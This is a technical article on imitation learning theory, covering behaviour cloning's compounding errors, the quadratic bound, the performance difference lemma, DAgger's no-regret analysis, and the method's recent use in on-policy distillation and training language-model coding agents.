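# No-regret imitation learning and the limit set by the expert's performance

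## Imitating an expert when mistakes change what the learner sees

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, learns to make decisions by copying a person or system that already makes them, called the expert. Engineers use it for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to program, such as steering a car, placing the feet of a walking robot and flying between trees (Bagnell, 2015, *An Invitation to Imitation*). Theorists study how much worse than the expert the learner can be, and which kinds of training keep the difference small.

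Many of the answers build on two algorithms. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, and Ross and Bagnell (2014) extended it to AggreVaTe in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. Both algorithms let the learner act, then consult the expert about the situations the learner reached. Both guarantee that the learner's cost is at most the expert's cost plus some error terms. The guarantees therefore compare the learner with the expert, whether the expert is good or bad at the task.

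### States, actions and costs

When a car is driven on a road, its state s at each moment covers its position, heading and speed. The driver picks an action a, such as a steering angle, and the car moves into a new state. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the expert's policy is π_E. The learner can represent only the policies in a class Π, such as those that a neural network of a certain size can compute. One run of the task consists of T decisions, and T is called the horizon (some recent papers write H).

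Every decision has a cost C(s,a) between 0 and 1. In the car example, the cost could be 0 for each step on the road and 1 for each step off it. J(π) is the expected total cost of running policy π for T steps, so it lies between 0 and T.

Suppose someone runs the same policy many times and notes where the car is at step t. The notes approximate a probability distribution, d_π^t, over the states that π visits at that step. Averaging over all T steps gives d_π, the distribution of states that π visits over a whole run. The total cost is then

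J(π) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} E_{s∼d_π^t} [ C(s,π) ],

where E denotes an expected value, s∼d_π^t means that s comes from the distribution d_π^t, and C(s,π) is the expected cost of the action that π picks in s.

The policy enters this formula twice, because it determines both the action in each state and which states come up. Standard supervised learning assumes that the examples in training and in use come from the same source, whatever the predictor does. A spam filter fits this assumption, since classifying one message does not change which message arrives next. A driver's errors break it, because the road looks different from a car that has drifted towards the verge.

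### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to imitate an expert is to record the states it visits and the actions it takes, then fit a predictor to these pairs by supervised learning. This is called behaviour cloning, and it involves no further interaction after the recording. The learner often has no access to the true cost C, so training minimises a surrogate loss ℓ(s,π) that measures disagreement with the expert. The simplest choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the learner's action differs from the expert's and 0 otherwise. Behaviour cloning looks for the policy in Π with the lowest average ℓ over d_{π_E}, the expert's distribution of states.

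Pomerleau noticed the weakness of this method early. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University using a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. A person drove for about five minutes while the network learned to predict the person's steering direction from the current image. Pomerleau observed that a person who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to recover from misalignment, although the network will sometimes stray when it drives by itself.

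To fix this, Pomerleau used software to shift and rotate each image into 14 extra views, as if the van were as much as 1.25 metres to one side or pointed as much as 6 degrees off course. A simple steering model supplied the correction for each view. The method worked because the camera's position relative to the ground was known, so software could calculate the right steering for views nobody had driven through, but few tasks allow such a calculation.

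Bagnell diagnoses the problem more cleanly with a racing game in which a learner maps screen images to steering angles. After behaviour cloning, the car fell off the track three or four times per lap. The usual causes of error in supervised learning didn't explain these failures. A linear predictor was rich enough for the task, held-out error was close to training error, and no amount of additional training data reduced the failures to the level that interactive training reached. The held-out test could hardly have revealed the problem, because its images also came from the expert's driving.

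The learner made a small error, and the car left the centre of the road. The images there looked unlike most of the training images, so the learner was more likely to make another error, and that error took the car further from the centre. Researchers call this compounding errors.

### The quadratic bound

How bad can the compounding get? Let ε be the learner's error rate on the expert's states, meaning the 0-1 loss averaged over d_{π_E}. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the classical answer, which holds for any cost function between 0 and 1:

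J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T²ε.

The square in T²ε can be explained with two identical cars that start in the same state and face the same chance events, one driven by the expert and the other by the learner. The cars stay in the same state as long as the learner copies every action, so the first disagreement must happen in a state that the expert visits, where ε applies. A run of the expert contains Tε disagreements on average, so the probability of at least one is at most Tε. After the first disagreement, the learner may be in states that the training data never covered, where the error rate ε does not limit its behaviour. In the worst case it incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying the bounds on the probability and the loss gives T²ε.

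*DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, lecture notes by Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues (2025), gives a slightly smaller figure, εT(T−1)/2, because it assumes the same chance of error at every step and counts only the steps after the mistake. Both figures grow quadratically in T.

For a task of T = 100 decisions and a learner with ε = 0.01, which agrees with the expert on 99 per cent of the expert's states, the bound adds 100² × 0.01 = 100 to the expert's cost. But the total cost of 100 decisions can never exceed 100, so the inequality holds for every policy, however bad. The bound excludes nothing unless the error rate is below 1/T, and it limits the extra cost to 1 only if the error rate is at most 1/T², here one mistake in 10,000 decisions. If errors did not compound, the learner with ε = 0.01 would already meet that target, since it would make one mistake per run and that mistake would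 add at most 1 to the cost.

A cleverer proof cannot rescue the general bound, because it is tight: there are problems in which the learner does as badly as the formula allows. Ross and Bagnell constructed one in which behaviour cloning ends up with

J(π) = (1 − εT) J(π_E) + T²ε.

The right-hand side describes a learner that, with probability εT, incurs the full cost at all T steps and otherwise does exactly as well as the expert. At T = 100 and ε = 0.01, εT is 1. This fits a learner that always takes the wrong action at the first decision and would agree with the expert at the other 99. Its average error on the expert's states is only 1 per cent, but its total cost is 100.

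Such an example is extreme, since every error falls on the one decision that matters most. An example from Kääriäinen (2006), which Ross and colleagues cite, is less contrived. A learner predicts the next item in a sequence, and in training it has the correct previous item as input. In use it must rely on its own previous prediction. The expected number of mistakes over a sequence of length T is then

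T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^{T+1}) / (4ε) + 1/2.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 29 mistakes, compared with one if errors were independent. That is well short of 100, but still many for a learner that scored 99 per cent in training. For small ε, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T²ε.

These are worst cases over all problems and all learners with a given ε. Newer analyses remove the T² under further conditions, mainly that the class Π contains the expert's policy. In other settings, error can grow faster than T². The 0-1 loss counts how often the learner's action differs from the expert's, which suits a choice between "left" and "right" better than control of a robot arm whose every movement is slightly off. For robotic control, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that a policy's error can compound exponentially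 with the horizon, as 2^T, even when the policy satisfies a standard bound on supervised error. The error grows more slowly when the robot commits to several actions at a time or acts on older observations.

### Cost-to-go and the performance difference lemma

The error rate ε counts all disagreements equally, although some do far more harm than others. Measuring that harm requires accounting for what happens afterwards. The cost-to-go Q_E(s,a) is the expected remaining cost if the driver takes action a in state s and the expert acts from then on. V_E(s) is the expected remaining cost if the expert also chooses the action in s. Both depend on how many steps remain, so it is simplest to treat time as part of the state.

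Suppose that 20 steps remain and the expert would keep the car on the road throughout, so V_E(s) = 0. Steering right puts the car on a grass verge, and with the expert driving from then on, it spends three steps off the road in total. Then Q_E(s, right) = 3, so that one action adds Q_E(s, right) − V_E(s) = 3 steps off the road. If there is a cliff instead of the verge, the car never gets back and the difference is 20, although the 0-1 loss is 1 in both cases.

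An identity known as the performance difference lemma connects these prices to total cost. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for rewards that shrink by a constant factor with each step into the future. For costs and a fixed horizon it becomes

J(π) − J(π_E) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} E_{s∼d_π^t} [ Q_E(s,π) − V_E(s) ],

where Q_E(s,π) is the expected value of Q_E(s,a) for the action a that π picks. In words, the gap between learner and expert equals the sum, over all time steps, of the average price of the learner's action in the states the learner visits.

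The proof needs nothing beyond careful bookkeeping. Ross and colleagues do it by handing the wheel from learner to expert one step later each time. Let M_k be the expected total cost of a run in which the learner makes the first k decisions and the expert makes the rest. Then M_0 = J(π_E), because the expert drives throughout, and M_T = J(π), because the learner does. The gap between them is the sum of the intermediate differences:

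J(π) − J(π_E) = (M_1 − M_0) + (M_2 − M_1) + … + (M_T − M_{T−1}).

In the runs that define M_t and M_{t−1}, the learner makes the first t − 1 decisions, so both runs have the same expected cost before step t, and the state s at step t is drawn from d_π^t. The runs differ only in who acts at step t, since the expert makes every later decision. The expected cost from step t onward is Q_E(s,π) if the learner acts, as in the run for M_t, and V_E(s) if the expert acts, as in the run for M_{t−1}. M_t − M_{t−1} is therefore the expected value of Q_E(s,π) − V_E(s) over d_π^t, and summing these differences gives the lemma.

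With three decisions, for example, the four costs might be M_0 = 0.2, M_1 = 0.2, M_2 = 1.1 and M_3 = 1.3. The learner's cost is then 1.1 higher than the expert's, and the learner's second decision accounts for 0.9 of that. Sun's *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (2021) gives another proof, which splits off the first decision and applies the same step to the rest of the run.

The lemma is an equality and holds for any two policies, so the learner and the expert can also trade places in it. This gives

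J(π) − J(π_E) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} E_{s∼d_{π_E}^t} [ V_π(s) − Q_π(s,π_E) ],

where V_π and Q_π are costs-to-go with the learner in charge afterwards. Here the states are the expert's, which are the ones behaviour cloning trains on, but the price of a mistake depends on how the learner copes after making it. Training provides no check on that price, which can be as high as T. Since mistakes occur at a rate of ε over T steps, the quadratic bound follows again.

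In the lemma's original form, the effect of a mistake depends on how well the expert would recover from it. The expert can often recover with little loss of performance, and can demonstrate how. The difficulty is instead in collecting the states, because they are the ones the learner visits. The only general way to collect them is to run the learner's policy, as DAgger and AggreVaTe do. Every guarantee for these algorithms is an upper bound on the sum in the lemma. The analysis of DAgger bounds how often the learner disagrees with the expert and how much a disagreement can hurt performance, while AggreVaTe trains on Q_E itself.

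The proof doesn't require the expert to be good at the task. "Expert" means only the policy that the learner consults, but the notation in the literature obscures this. Ross and colleagues write π⋆ for the expert, while Kakade and Langford use the same symbol for an optimal policy, and Bagnell and colleagues use it for the best policy in the learner's class. In the experiments of 2010 and 2011, the expert was a human player in the racing game and a near-optimal planning program in Super Mario Bros. The proof would also apply if the expert were a tired driver who brakes too late at every bend. V_E would then include the cost of braking late, and in a state just before a bend, braking earlier than the driver does can have a Q_E below V_E, which makes its term in the sum negative.

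## DAgger and the reduction to no-regret online learning

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, lets the learner act and has the expert label the states that result. In the driving example, the learner steers while a human driver in the passenger seat records the steering angle they would have chosen at each moment. The car follows the learner's steering, so it still drifts, and the driver's corrections enter the training data. Pomerleau had to produce such corrections artificially by shifting camera images.

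### The algorithm

Ross and colleagues set out the procedure as a loop over N rounds:

1. In round 1 the expert performs the task. The states it visits and the actions it takes form the first dataset.
2. A supervised learning method fits a policy to the whole dataset.
3. The learner performs the task with this policy, for one or more runs of T steps.
4. The expert labels every state in these runs with the action it would have taken there.
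5. The new pairs of states and actions join the dataset, which keeps all the earlier pairs, and the next round begins at step 2.

The algorithm returns the policy that does best in validation. Stopping after the first fit would give behaviour cloning. Each later round adds states that the learner reached through its own errors.

The first few policies can be so poor that their runs consist mostly of states that a better policy would never reach. A car in a ditch yields many labels for cars in ditches. The algorithm therefore allows the expert to make some of the decisions while the data come in. At each step of round i, the expert acts with probability β_i and the learner's current policy π_i acts otherwise. This gives the mixed policy

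μ_i = β_i π_E + (1 − β_i) π_i.

The expert labels every state, whether the expert or the learner acted there. One schedule halves β_i each round (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on). The simplest sets β_1 = 1 and every later β_i to 0. The analysis requires only that the average of the β_i tends to zero as the number of rounds grows, because the final learner has to act without the expert.

### Losses that depend on earlier choices

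In each round of online learning, a player makes a choice, then sees that round's loss function and incurs the loss of that choice. The loss functions can change arbitrarily between rounds, even in response to the player's earlier choices. This framework therefore suits imitation learning, where the learner's policy determines which states it encounters next.

In DAgger the player's choice in round i is the policy π_i, and the loss function is

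ℓ_i(π) = E_{s∼d_{μ_i}} [ ℓ(s,π) ],

the average disagreement with the expert on the states collected in that round. Once the expert has labelled these states, anyone can compute the loss of any policy on them, including policies that have never controlled the car. This makes it possible to ask afterwards which single policy would have had the lowest loss over all rounds. The average regret measures how much worse the player did than that policy:

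γ_N = (1/N) Σ_{i=1}^{N} ℓ_i(π_i) − ε_N, where ε_N = min_{π∈Π} (1/N) Σ_{i=1}^{N} ℓ_i(π).

If a learner's losses over three rounds are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the best single policy would have averaged 0.15, then ε_3 is 0.15 and the average regret γ_3 is 0.05. An algorithm is no-regret if γ_N tends to zero or below as N grows.

Follow-The-Leader chooses, in each round, the policy with the lowest total loss over all the rounds so far. DAgger's retraining step does this, since fitting a policy to the accumulated dataset minimises the sum of the past losses. Discarding the old data would give a policy that is best for the latest round only.

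Follow-The-Leader is not always a no-regret algorithm. Suppose a policy is a single number x between −1 and 1, and the loss is x/2 in round 1 and then alternates between −x and x. After round 1 the leader is x = −1, which has a loss of 1 in round 2. The total loss is now −x/2, so the leader becomes x = 1, which has a loss of 1 in round 3. The same thing happens in every later round. Choosing x = 0 every time would give a total loss of 0, so the average regret approaches 1.

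The theorem avoids this failure by assuming that the losses are strongly convex, which means that they curve upwards at least as steeply as some parabola. Adding one more such loss to a sum of n moves the minimum by only about 1/n, so the leader can't keep jumping. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, give the resulting bound for AggreVaTe and treat DAgger as a special case:

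γ_N ≤ (G²/2α) · (ln N + 1)/N,

where G limits the slope of the losses and α is their minimum curvature. Other no-regret algorithms can replace Follow-The-Leader without changing the rest of the argument. But the loss of a neural network is not convex in the network's weights, so for most current learners the assumption fails or nobody can check it, even where the method works well.

"No regret" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because regret compares the learner only with the best policy in its own class Π, using the surrogate loss. If every policy in Π disagrees with the expert in at least 20 per cent of the states, a learner with zero regret does too. If the expert brakes too late at every bend, a policy that brakes equally late has a surrogate loss of zero, whatever the consequences on the road. The best policy in Π is also never run, so its loss is measured on states that other policies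 reached, which may be quite unlike those it would reach itself.

### From low regret to a good policy

The proof is short if the expert never takes control during data collection, so that β_i = 0 and μ_i = π_i. Then ℓ_i(π_i) is the loss of policy i on the states that policy i itself visits, the states that appear in the performance difference lemma. The lowest of N numbers is at most their average, and by the definition of regret that average is ε_N + γ_N. Therefore

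min_i E_{s∼d_{π_i}} [ ℓ(s,π_i) ] ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

Thus, if the regret is small and the best policy in hindsight has a low loss, at least one policy in the sequence has a low loss on its own states. The "reduction" in the title of the 2011 paper refers to turning a problem in which the policy changes the data into one of keeping regret low, for which algorithms already exist.

When the expert does take control at times, the states of round i are no longer quite the learner's own. In a run of T steps, the learner makes every decision with probability (1 − β_i)^T, which is at least 1 − Tβ_i. The measured loss of π_i can therefore differ from its loss on its own states by at most 2ℓ_max · min(1, Tβ_i), where ℓ_max is the largest possible loss in one state. Averaging this over the rounds gives the full bound of Ross and colleagues:

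min_i E_{s∼d_{π_i}} [ ℓ(s,π_i) ] ≤ ε_N + γ_N + (2ℓ_max/N) Σ_{i=1}^{N} min(1, Tβ_i).

For T = 100 and a β_i that halves each round, the sum is about 8.6 no matter how many more rounds follow. With ℓ_max = 1, the last term is then about 17/N, which falls to 0.01 after about 1,700 rounds. If the expert acts only in round 1, the term is 2/N and reaches 0.01 after 200 rounds. Both γ_N and this last term approach zero as N grows, but ε_N may not. It depends mainly on how closely the policies in Π can match the expert.

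### The recoverability constant

So far the bound limits only how often the learner disagrees with the expert. Turning it into a bound on the task cost requires a limit on the harm that one disagreement can do. Let u be a number such that

Q_E(s,a) − V_E(s) ≤ u

for every action a and every state s that the learner visits. This recoverability constant is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over afterwards. In the earlier example of a car beside a grass verge, steering off the road added 3 to the cost, so u has to be at least 3.

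Each of the T terms in the performance difference lemma is the expected value of Q_E(s,π) − V_E(s) on the learner's states. When the learner picks the same action as the expert, the difference is zero, and otherwise it is at most u. The probability of picking a different action is at most the surrogate loss, as long as ℓ is the 0-1 loss or an upper bound on it. A policy with an average loss of ε on its own states therefore satisfies

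J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + uTε.

DAgger finds a policy whose loss is at most ε_N plus terms that shrink roughly as 1/N. Multiplying those terms by uT leaves a constant if N is about uT, up to logarithmic factors. After that many rounds, the sequence contains a policy π̂ with

J(π̂) ≤ J(π_E) + uTε_N + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an amount that doesn't grow with T. For T = 100, ε_N = 0.01 and u = 2, the middle term is 2. Behaviour cloning with the same error rate had a bound of 100.

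But the two error rates may differ in practice. Behaviour cloning's ε is an average over the expert's states, while ε_N is an average over all the states that the policies in the sequence visited. The latter states are often more varied and harder to fit, so ε_N may be larger for the same class of policies. DAgger keeps its advantage only if ε_N/ε is less than T/u.

How large u is depends on the task and the expert. If the task cost is disagreement with the expert, u is at most 1. If the expert gets back to its usual states within a few steps of any mistake, u doesn't grow with the length of the task. But DAgger can't teach a learner to recover from mistakes that the expert can't recover from, such as driving over the cliff. In such cases u can be as large as T, so the middle term becomes T²ε_N and the bound is quadratic, as in behaviour cloning.

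The bound adds uTε_N to the expert's cost, J(π_E). Since ε_N is a rate of disagreement, uTε_N can't be negative, so the bound never falls below the expert's cost.

### Learning from a limited number of runs

The bounds above assume that the learner observes ℓ_i exactly, which would take infinitely many runs in every round. With m runs per round, the learner minimises the loss on a sample instead. The runs are not independent, since the outcome of one round affects the policy of the next. Given everything that happened before, though, the sampling error of each new run is zero on average, and this is enough for a standard inequality (Azuma-Hoeffding) to apply. With probability at least 1 − δ, the extra error is at most

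ℓ_max √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (mN) ).

Suppose that T = 100, ℓ_max = 1 and δ = 0.05. Reducing the extra error to 1/T = 0.01 then takes about 60,000 runs (mN), with the expert labelling all 100 states in each. Keeping the extra task cost at 1 when u = 2 requires halving that error, which takes four times as many runs, about 240,000. Ross and colleagues note that a finer analysis based on strong convexity may need only on the order of T ln(T/δ) runs. These figures are a poor guide to how much data a real task needs, and their own driving experiment used 20 laps.

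### One good policy in the sequence

The theorem guarantees that at least one policy in the sequence is good, but it doesn't identify which one. Finding it requires more runs to validate every policy. Picking a policy at random from the sequence and running it for the whole task also satisfies the bound in expectation, because the proof limits the average loss. Many practitioners keep the last policy, which was trained on the most data. That would be sensible in ordinary supervised learning, but here the policy also affects which states come up, and the last policy's effect on them has been tested the least.

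Cheng and Boots use a two-step task to show how badly this can fail. The state starts at s_1 = 0, the first action moves it to s_2 = θ(s_1 + a_1), and the only cost is (s_2 − a_2)². The expert picks an action equal to the current state, so its cost is zero. Each of the learner's policies uses a fixed number x as its action at both steps. Its cost is (θx − x)² = (θ − 1)²x², so the learner's class contains a perfect policy, x = 0.

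In this example, θ = 10 and the first policy is x_1 = 1. The learner uses AggreVaTe, which trains on the costs that follow each action. The first action doesn't affect these costs, because the expert would follow it with a zero-cost action, so only the second step matters. In round 1 the learner reaches s_2 = 10, where the best action is 10, so the next policy is x_2 = 10. That policy reaches s_2 = 100. The best single action for the states 10 and 100 is their average, so x_3 = 55. This policy reaches s_2 = 550, and the average of 10, 100 and 550 gives x_4 = 220. The costs of the four policies are 81, 8,100, about 245,000 and about 3.9 million.

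DAgger would add the label 0 for the state s_1 = 0 in every round, which halves the pull towards large numbers under a squared loss. Its policies would be 1, 5, 15 and 35, so they would still get worse each round.

Each retraining step is correct for the data collected so far, but every new policy moves the state beyond those in the data. The policy x = 0 never becomes the leader. It would incur no loss if the learner ran it, but its loss on the state 10, which another policy reached, is 100. The regret bound still holds, but it is of little use because ε_N is enormous.

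With θ = 0.5 the same procedure gives 1, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.3125, and continues towards 0. For general problems, Cheng and Boots define θ as the sensitivity of the loss's slope to a change in the policy that collects the states, divided by the curvature α. If θ is below 1, the sequence converges, and the excess error of the last policy shrinks in proportion to N^{2(θ−1)} or faster. At θ = 0.5 this rate is 1/N. At θ = 0.9 the rate is slower, and halving the error takes 32 times as many rounds. If θ is above 1, the sequence diverges in some problems, such as the one just described.

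Two changes to the algorithm can restore stability. The first keeps the expert in partial control at a fixed rate instead of letting β_i fall to zero. The required rate can be very high; for θ = 10 and T = 2, the expert would have to make about 95 per cent of the decisions. This change also leaves a permanent error, since the learner never trains purely on its own states. The second adds a penalty for disagreeing with the expert on the expert's own states, which in practice means keeping a share of ordinary demonstrations in the training data. This multiplies the remaining error by a constant, which does much less harm than the first change if the learner's class is rich enough to make that error small.

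### The experiments of 2011

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In Super Tux Kart, the racing game described earlier, the learner computed a steering value five times per second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. The track floats in space, so errors can be counted as falls per lap. The human player labelled one lap of about 1,000 images in each round. After 5 rounds, DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did.

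For comparison, they ran SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that also trains on the learner's states. SMILe keeps all the policies it has trained and switches among them at random while driving, so the weak early ones still steer some of the time. After 20 rounds, it fell off the track about twice per lap.

The expert for Super Mario Bros. was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact consequences of each action. The learner saw only features of the screen image and chose which of four buttons to press. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 distance units long, and DAgger's policies covered about 3,000 on average. Under behaviour cloning, Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, because the planner always jumped well before reaching one and its runs contained no example of how to get free. DAgger's policies covered 3,030 units when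 the expert acted with a probability that halved each round, and 2,980 when it acted only in the first round. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that this small difference arose because the early datasets filled up with images of Mario standing in the same place when the expert did not occasionally help.

Handwriting recognition fits the framework less obviously. The program reads a word from left to right and uses its guess for the previous letter to help predict the next, so an early error changes later inputs. The expert's label is the correct letter. On about 6,600 words, a classifier that treated each letter separately got 82 per cent of the letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input, with the correct letter supplied in training, raised this to 83.6 per cent, and DAgger reached 85.5 per cent. The gain is modest because only a small part of the input depends on earlier guesses,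 so errors compound little.

### On-policy distillation

The same idea is now common in the training of language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and T is the length of the response. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model, which is usually larger or better trained. Training the student on texts the teacher wrote is behaviour cloning with the teacher as the expert. It has the same weakness, because a student that makes an early mistake has to continue from a text the teacher would not have written.

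In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, names DAgger as an inspiration. Its loss in state s is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence,

E_{a∼π(·|s)} [ log π(a|s) − log π_E(a|s) ],

where π(a|s) and π_E(a|s) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to token a. The loss is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, that token contributes a penalty of ln 10, or about 2.3. Unlike in the 2011 algorithm, the teacher doesn't supply its own action, and the student trains on fresh samples instead of an accumulating dataset. The source of the states is the same, though, and so is the standard of comparison, since the loss rewards only agreement with the teacher.

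In one example, the student must work out how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, and it treats the puzzle as plain arithmetic. The teacher, which solves the puzzle correctly, assigns high penalties to the tokens that begin the mistaken reasoning. It hardly penalises the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the preceding text. Each token's label therefore reflects what the teacher would write next in that state, even if the student has already made a mistake.

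Thinking Machines Lab started with an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 60 per cent on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, after behaviour cloning on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts, raised the score to 70 per cent. By extrapolation, further behaviour cloning would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. Distillation used 9 to 30 times less computation, depending on whether one counts producing the teacher's texts. The Qwen3 developers had reported a similar advantage over reinforcement learning. Their distilled model scored 74.4 per cent after 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6 per cent after 17,920 hours.

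Recent papers have begun to carry over the theoretical guarantees as well. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) treats its method as a form of DAgger and derives a bound that drops from T²ε to Tε. Diffusion language models produce text by refining many positions over several steps, and T is the number of steps. The bound assumes that the teacher is seldom uncertain in the states the student reaches, which is similar in role to the condition that u stays small. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves a guarantee relative to the teacher's expected reward, with a bound that includes a measure of how well the teacher can recover.

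DAgger's analysis takes the expert's label as the target in every state, however strange. This assumption is the weak point when the teacher is a language model, which may have no sensible way to continue a muddled text. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a teacher's guidance becomes less useful as the student's text gets longer. In some settings the teacher's scores reinforce repetitive or meaningless continuations, and in others the teacher gives wrong answers better average scores per token than correct ones.

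### Language-model agents

Compounding errors matter even more for agents, which are language models that act over many turns by running commands and editing files. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far students trained by behaviour cloning to fix software bugs drifted from the expert. They converted the students' and the expert's histories into numerical vectors and compared them turn by turn. The distance between them fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing.

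To counter this, they let the student begin each task and handed control to the expert at a random turn. They trained the student only on the expert's part of runs that ended with all tests passing. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 20.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, while its 32-billion-parameter expert scored 36.4 per cent. Mixing these corrected runs with ordinary demonstrations gave the best training data, which fits the theoretical case for keeping some of the expert's own states in the dataset. Lauffer and colleagues say that their method lacks DAgger's no-regret guarantee because only some of the states come from the student.

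Li, Qiang and colleagues (May 2026) stay closer to the original algorithm in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. They choose at random in each turn whether the student or the teacher acts, and the teacher labels every state. They trained two students, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 2,338 software tasks. They also tried a variant in which the student takes the first turns and the teacher finishes the run. They call it AggreVaTe-style, although it trains on the teacher's actions and not on costs.

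Li and colleagues do not report the benchmark score of the teacher, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct. Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* gives it as 51.9 per cent with the same agent software, and *InCoder-32B* (2026) lists the same figure.

| Percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 |
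| Behaviour cloning | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger-style training | 27.3 | 29.8 |
| Teacher, as measured by Nebius | 51.9 | 51.9 |

DAgger-style training gave the best result for both students. It closed about half of the original gap between the 8B student and the teacher, and about 40 per cent of the gap for the 4B student. These shares are approximate because the teacher and students were tested under different conditions. Nebius allowed the teacher about twice as much context, repaired some badly formatted commands and used 484 of the benchmark's tasks, while Li and colleagues used 466.

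They also measured how far the 4B student diverged from the teacher on states the student itself reached, which is the quantity DAgger's theorem is about. Under behaviour cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training went on. With DAgger-style training, it stayed close to 0.10.

The theorem does not cover this training procedure. The teacher's share of the turns, β_i, starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 per round but stops at 0.6, whereas the theorem requires the average β_i to approach zero. In a run of 40 turns at β_i = 0.6, the chance that the student makes every decision is 0.4^40, or about 1 in 10^16, so training almost never includes a run completed by the student alone. Each of the five rounds also trains only on a new batch, so the procedure is not Follow-The-Leader. The results are evidence that the teacher's labels are useful on states that the student's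 decisions helped produce. They do not show how much a schedule closer to the theorem would add, or how much of the remaining gap comes from the data and how much from students that cannot reproduce the teacher's decisions.

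## Realizability: whether the learner can represent the expert

The term uTε_N in DAgger's bound, which training can't remove, depends mainly on whether Π contains the expert's policy. The assumption that it does is called realizability. If the expert is deterministic and Π contains its policy, that policy matches every label and ε_N is zero. If Π doesn't contain the expert's policy, ε_N is usually positive, even when other policies in Π do the task just as well. If the expert uses information the learner never receives, ε_N stays positive however large the learner's network is, because no function of the learner's inputs can reproduce the labels.

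### When the class contains the expert

Behaviour cloning's classical bound grows with T², so one might expect DAgger to have a clear advantage when ε_N is zero. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the advantage is smaller than theorists had thought. They analysed cloning with the log loss, which adds up −log π(a|s) over all the actions a that the expert took. Developers train most language models with this loss. For a deterministic expert in Π, the cloned policy π̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

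J(π̂) − J(π_E) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of recorded expert runs, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and R is the most that a whole run can cost. The horizon T doesn't appear. For a million policies, δ = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the quantity log(|Π|/δ)/n is about 0.018, so the gap is of the order of 0.018R. With the constants included, the guaranteed figure is about 0.15R.

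When every policy in Π is deterministic, the result follows from a counting argument. For each policy, let ρ be the probability that it would disagree with the expert at least once during one of the expert's runs. The policy agrees with all n recorded runs with probability (1 − ρ)^n, which is at most e^{−ρn}. By a union bound over the |Π| policies, the probability that any policy with ρ above log(|Π|/δ)/n agrees with all n runs is at most δ. The expert is in Π, so at least one policy agrees with all n runs, and the learner can choose one that does. The learner and the expert go through the same states until their first disagreement, so their costs can differ in at most a fraction ρ of runs, and by at most R in each.

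Foster and colleagues extend this to classes that contain stochastic policies. The log loss suits this because its sum over a run equals the negative log-probability of the whole run, apart from terms that don't depend on the policy. Minimising it therefore finds the policy under which the recorded runs were most likely.

The older T²ε bound is still correct and tight for a given error rate ε, but ε is an average over steps, and very different policies can have the same average. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, a policy might make one mistake in every run, or a hundred mistakes in one run out of a hundred. The first policy can fail disastrously, but a single recorded run is enough to detect it. The second may go unnoticed in dozens of recorded runs, but it spoils only 1 per cent of its own runs. The T² result combines the slowest detection with the worst consequences, and the two don't occur together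 when Π contains the expert. If Π contained the expert's policy, one demonstration would be enough to choose it over the learner described earlier, which always takes the wrong first action.

The horizon can still affect the bound through R and |Π|. If every step can cost up to 1, R equals T and the gap grows linearly. If the learner also has a separate policy for each step, with no shared parameters, log|Π| also grows linearly with T, and the quadratic growth returns. For example, with T = 100, a million candidate policies for each step and 1,000 runs, cloning's bound is about 139, leaving out constants, which is more than the largest possible cost. A log-loss version of DAgger replaces R with the recoverability constant u, and for u = 2 its bound is about 4.6. If all the steps share one policy, DAgger's bound is still 4.6, but cloning's drops to 1.8. Nearly all learners in practice share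 parameters in this way.

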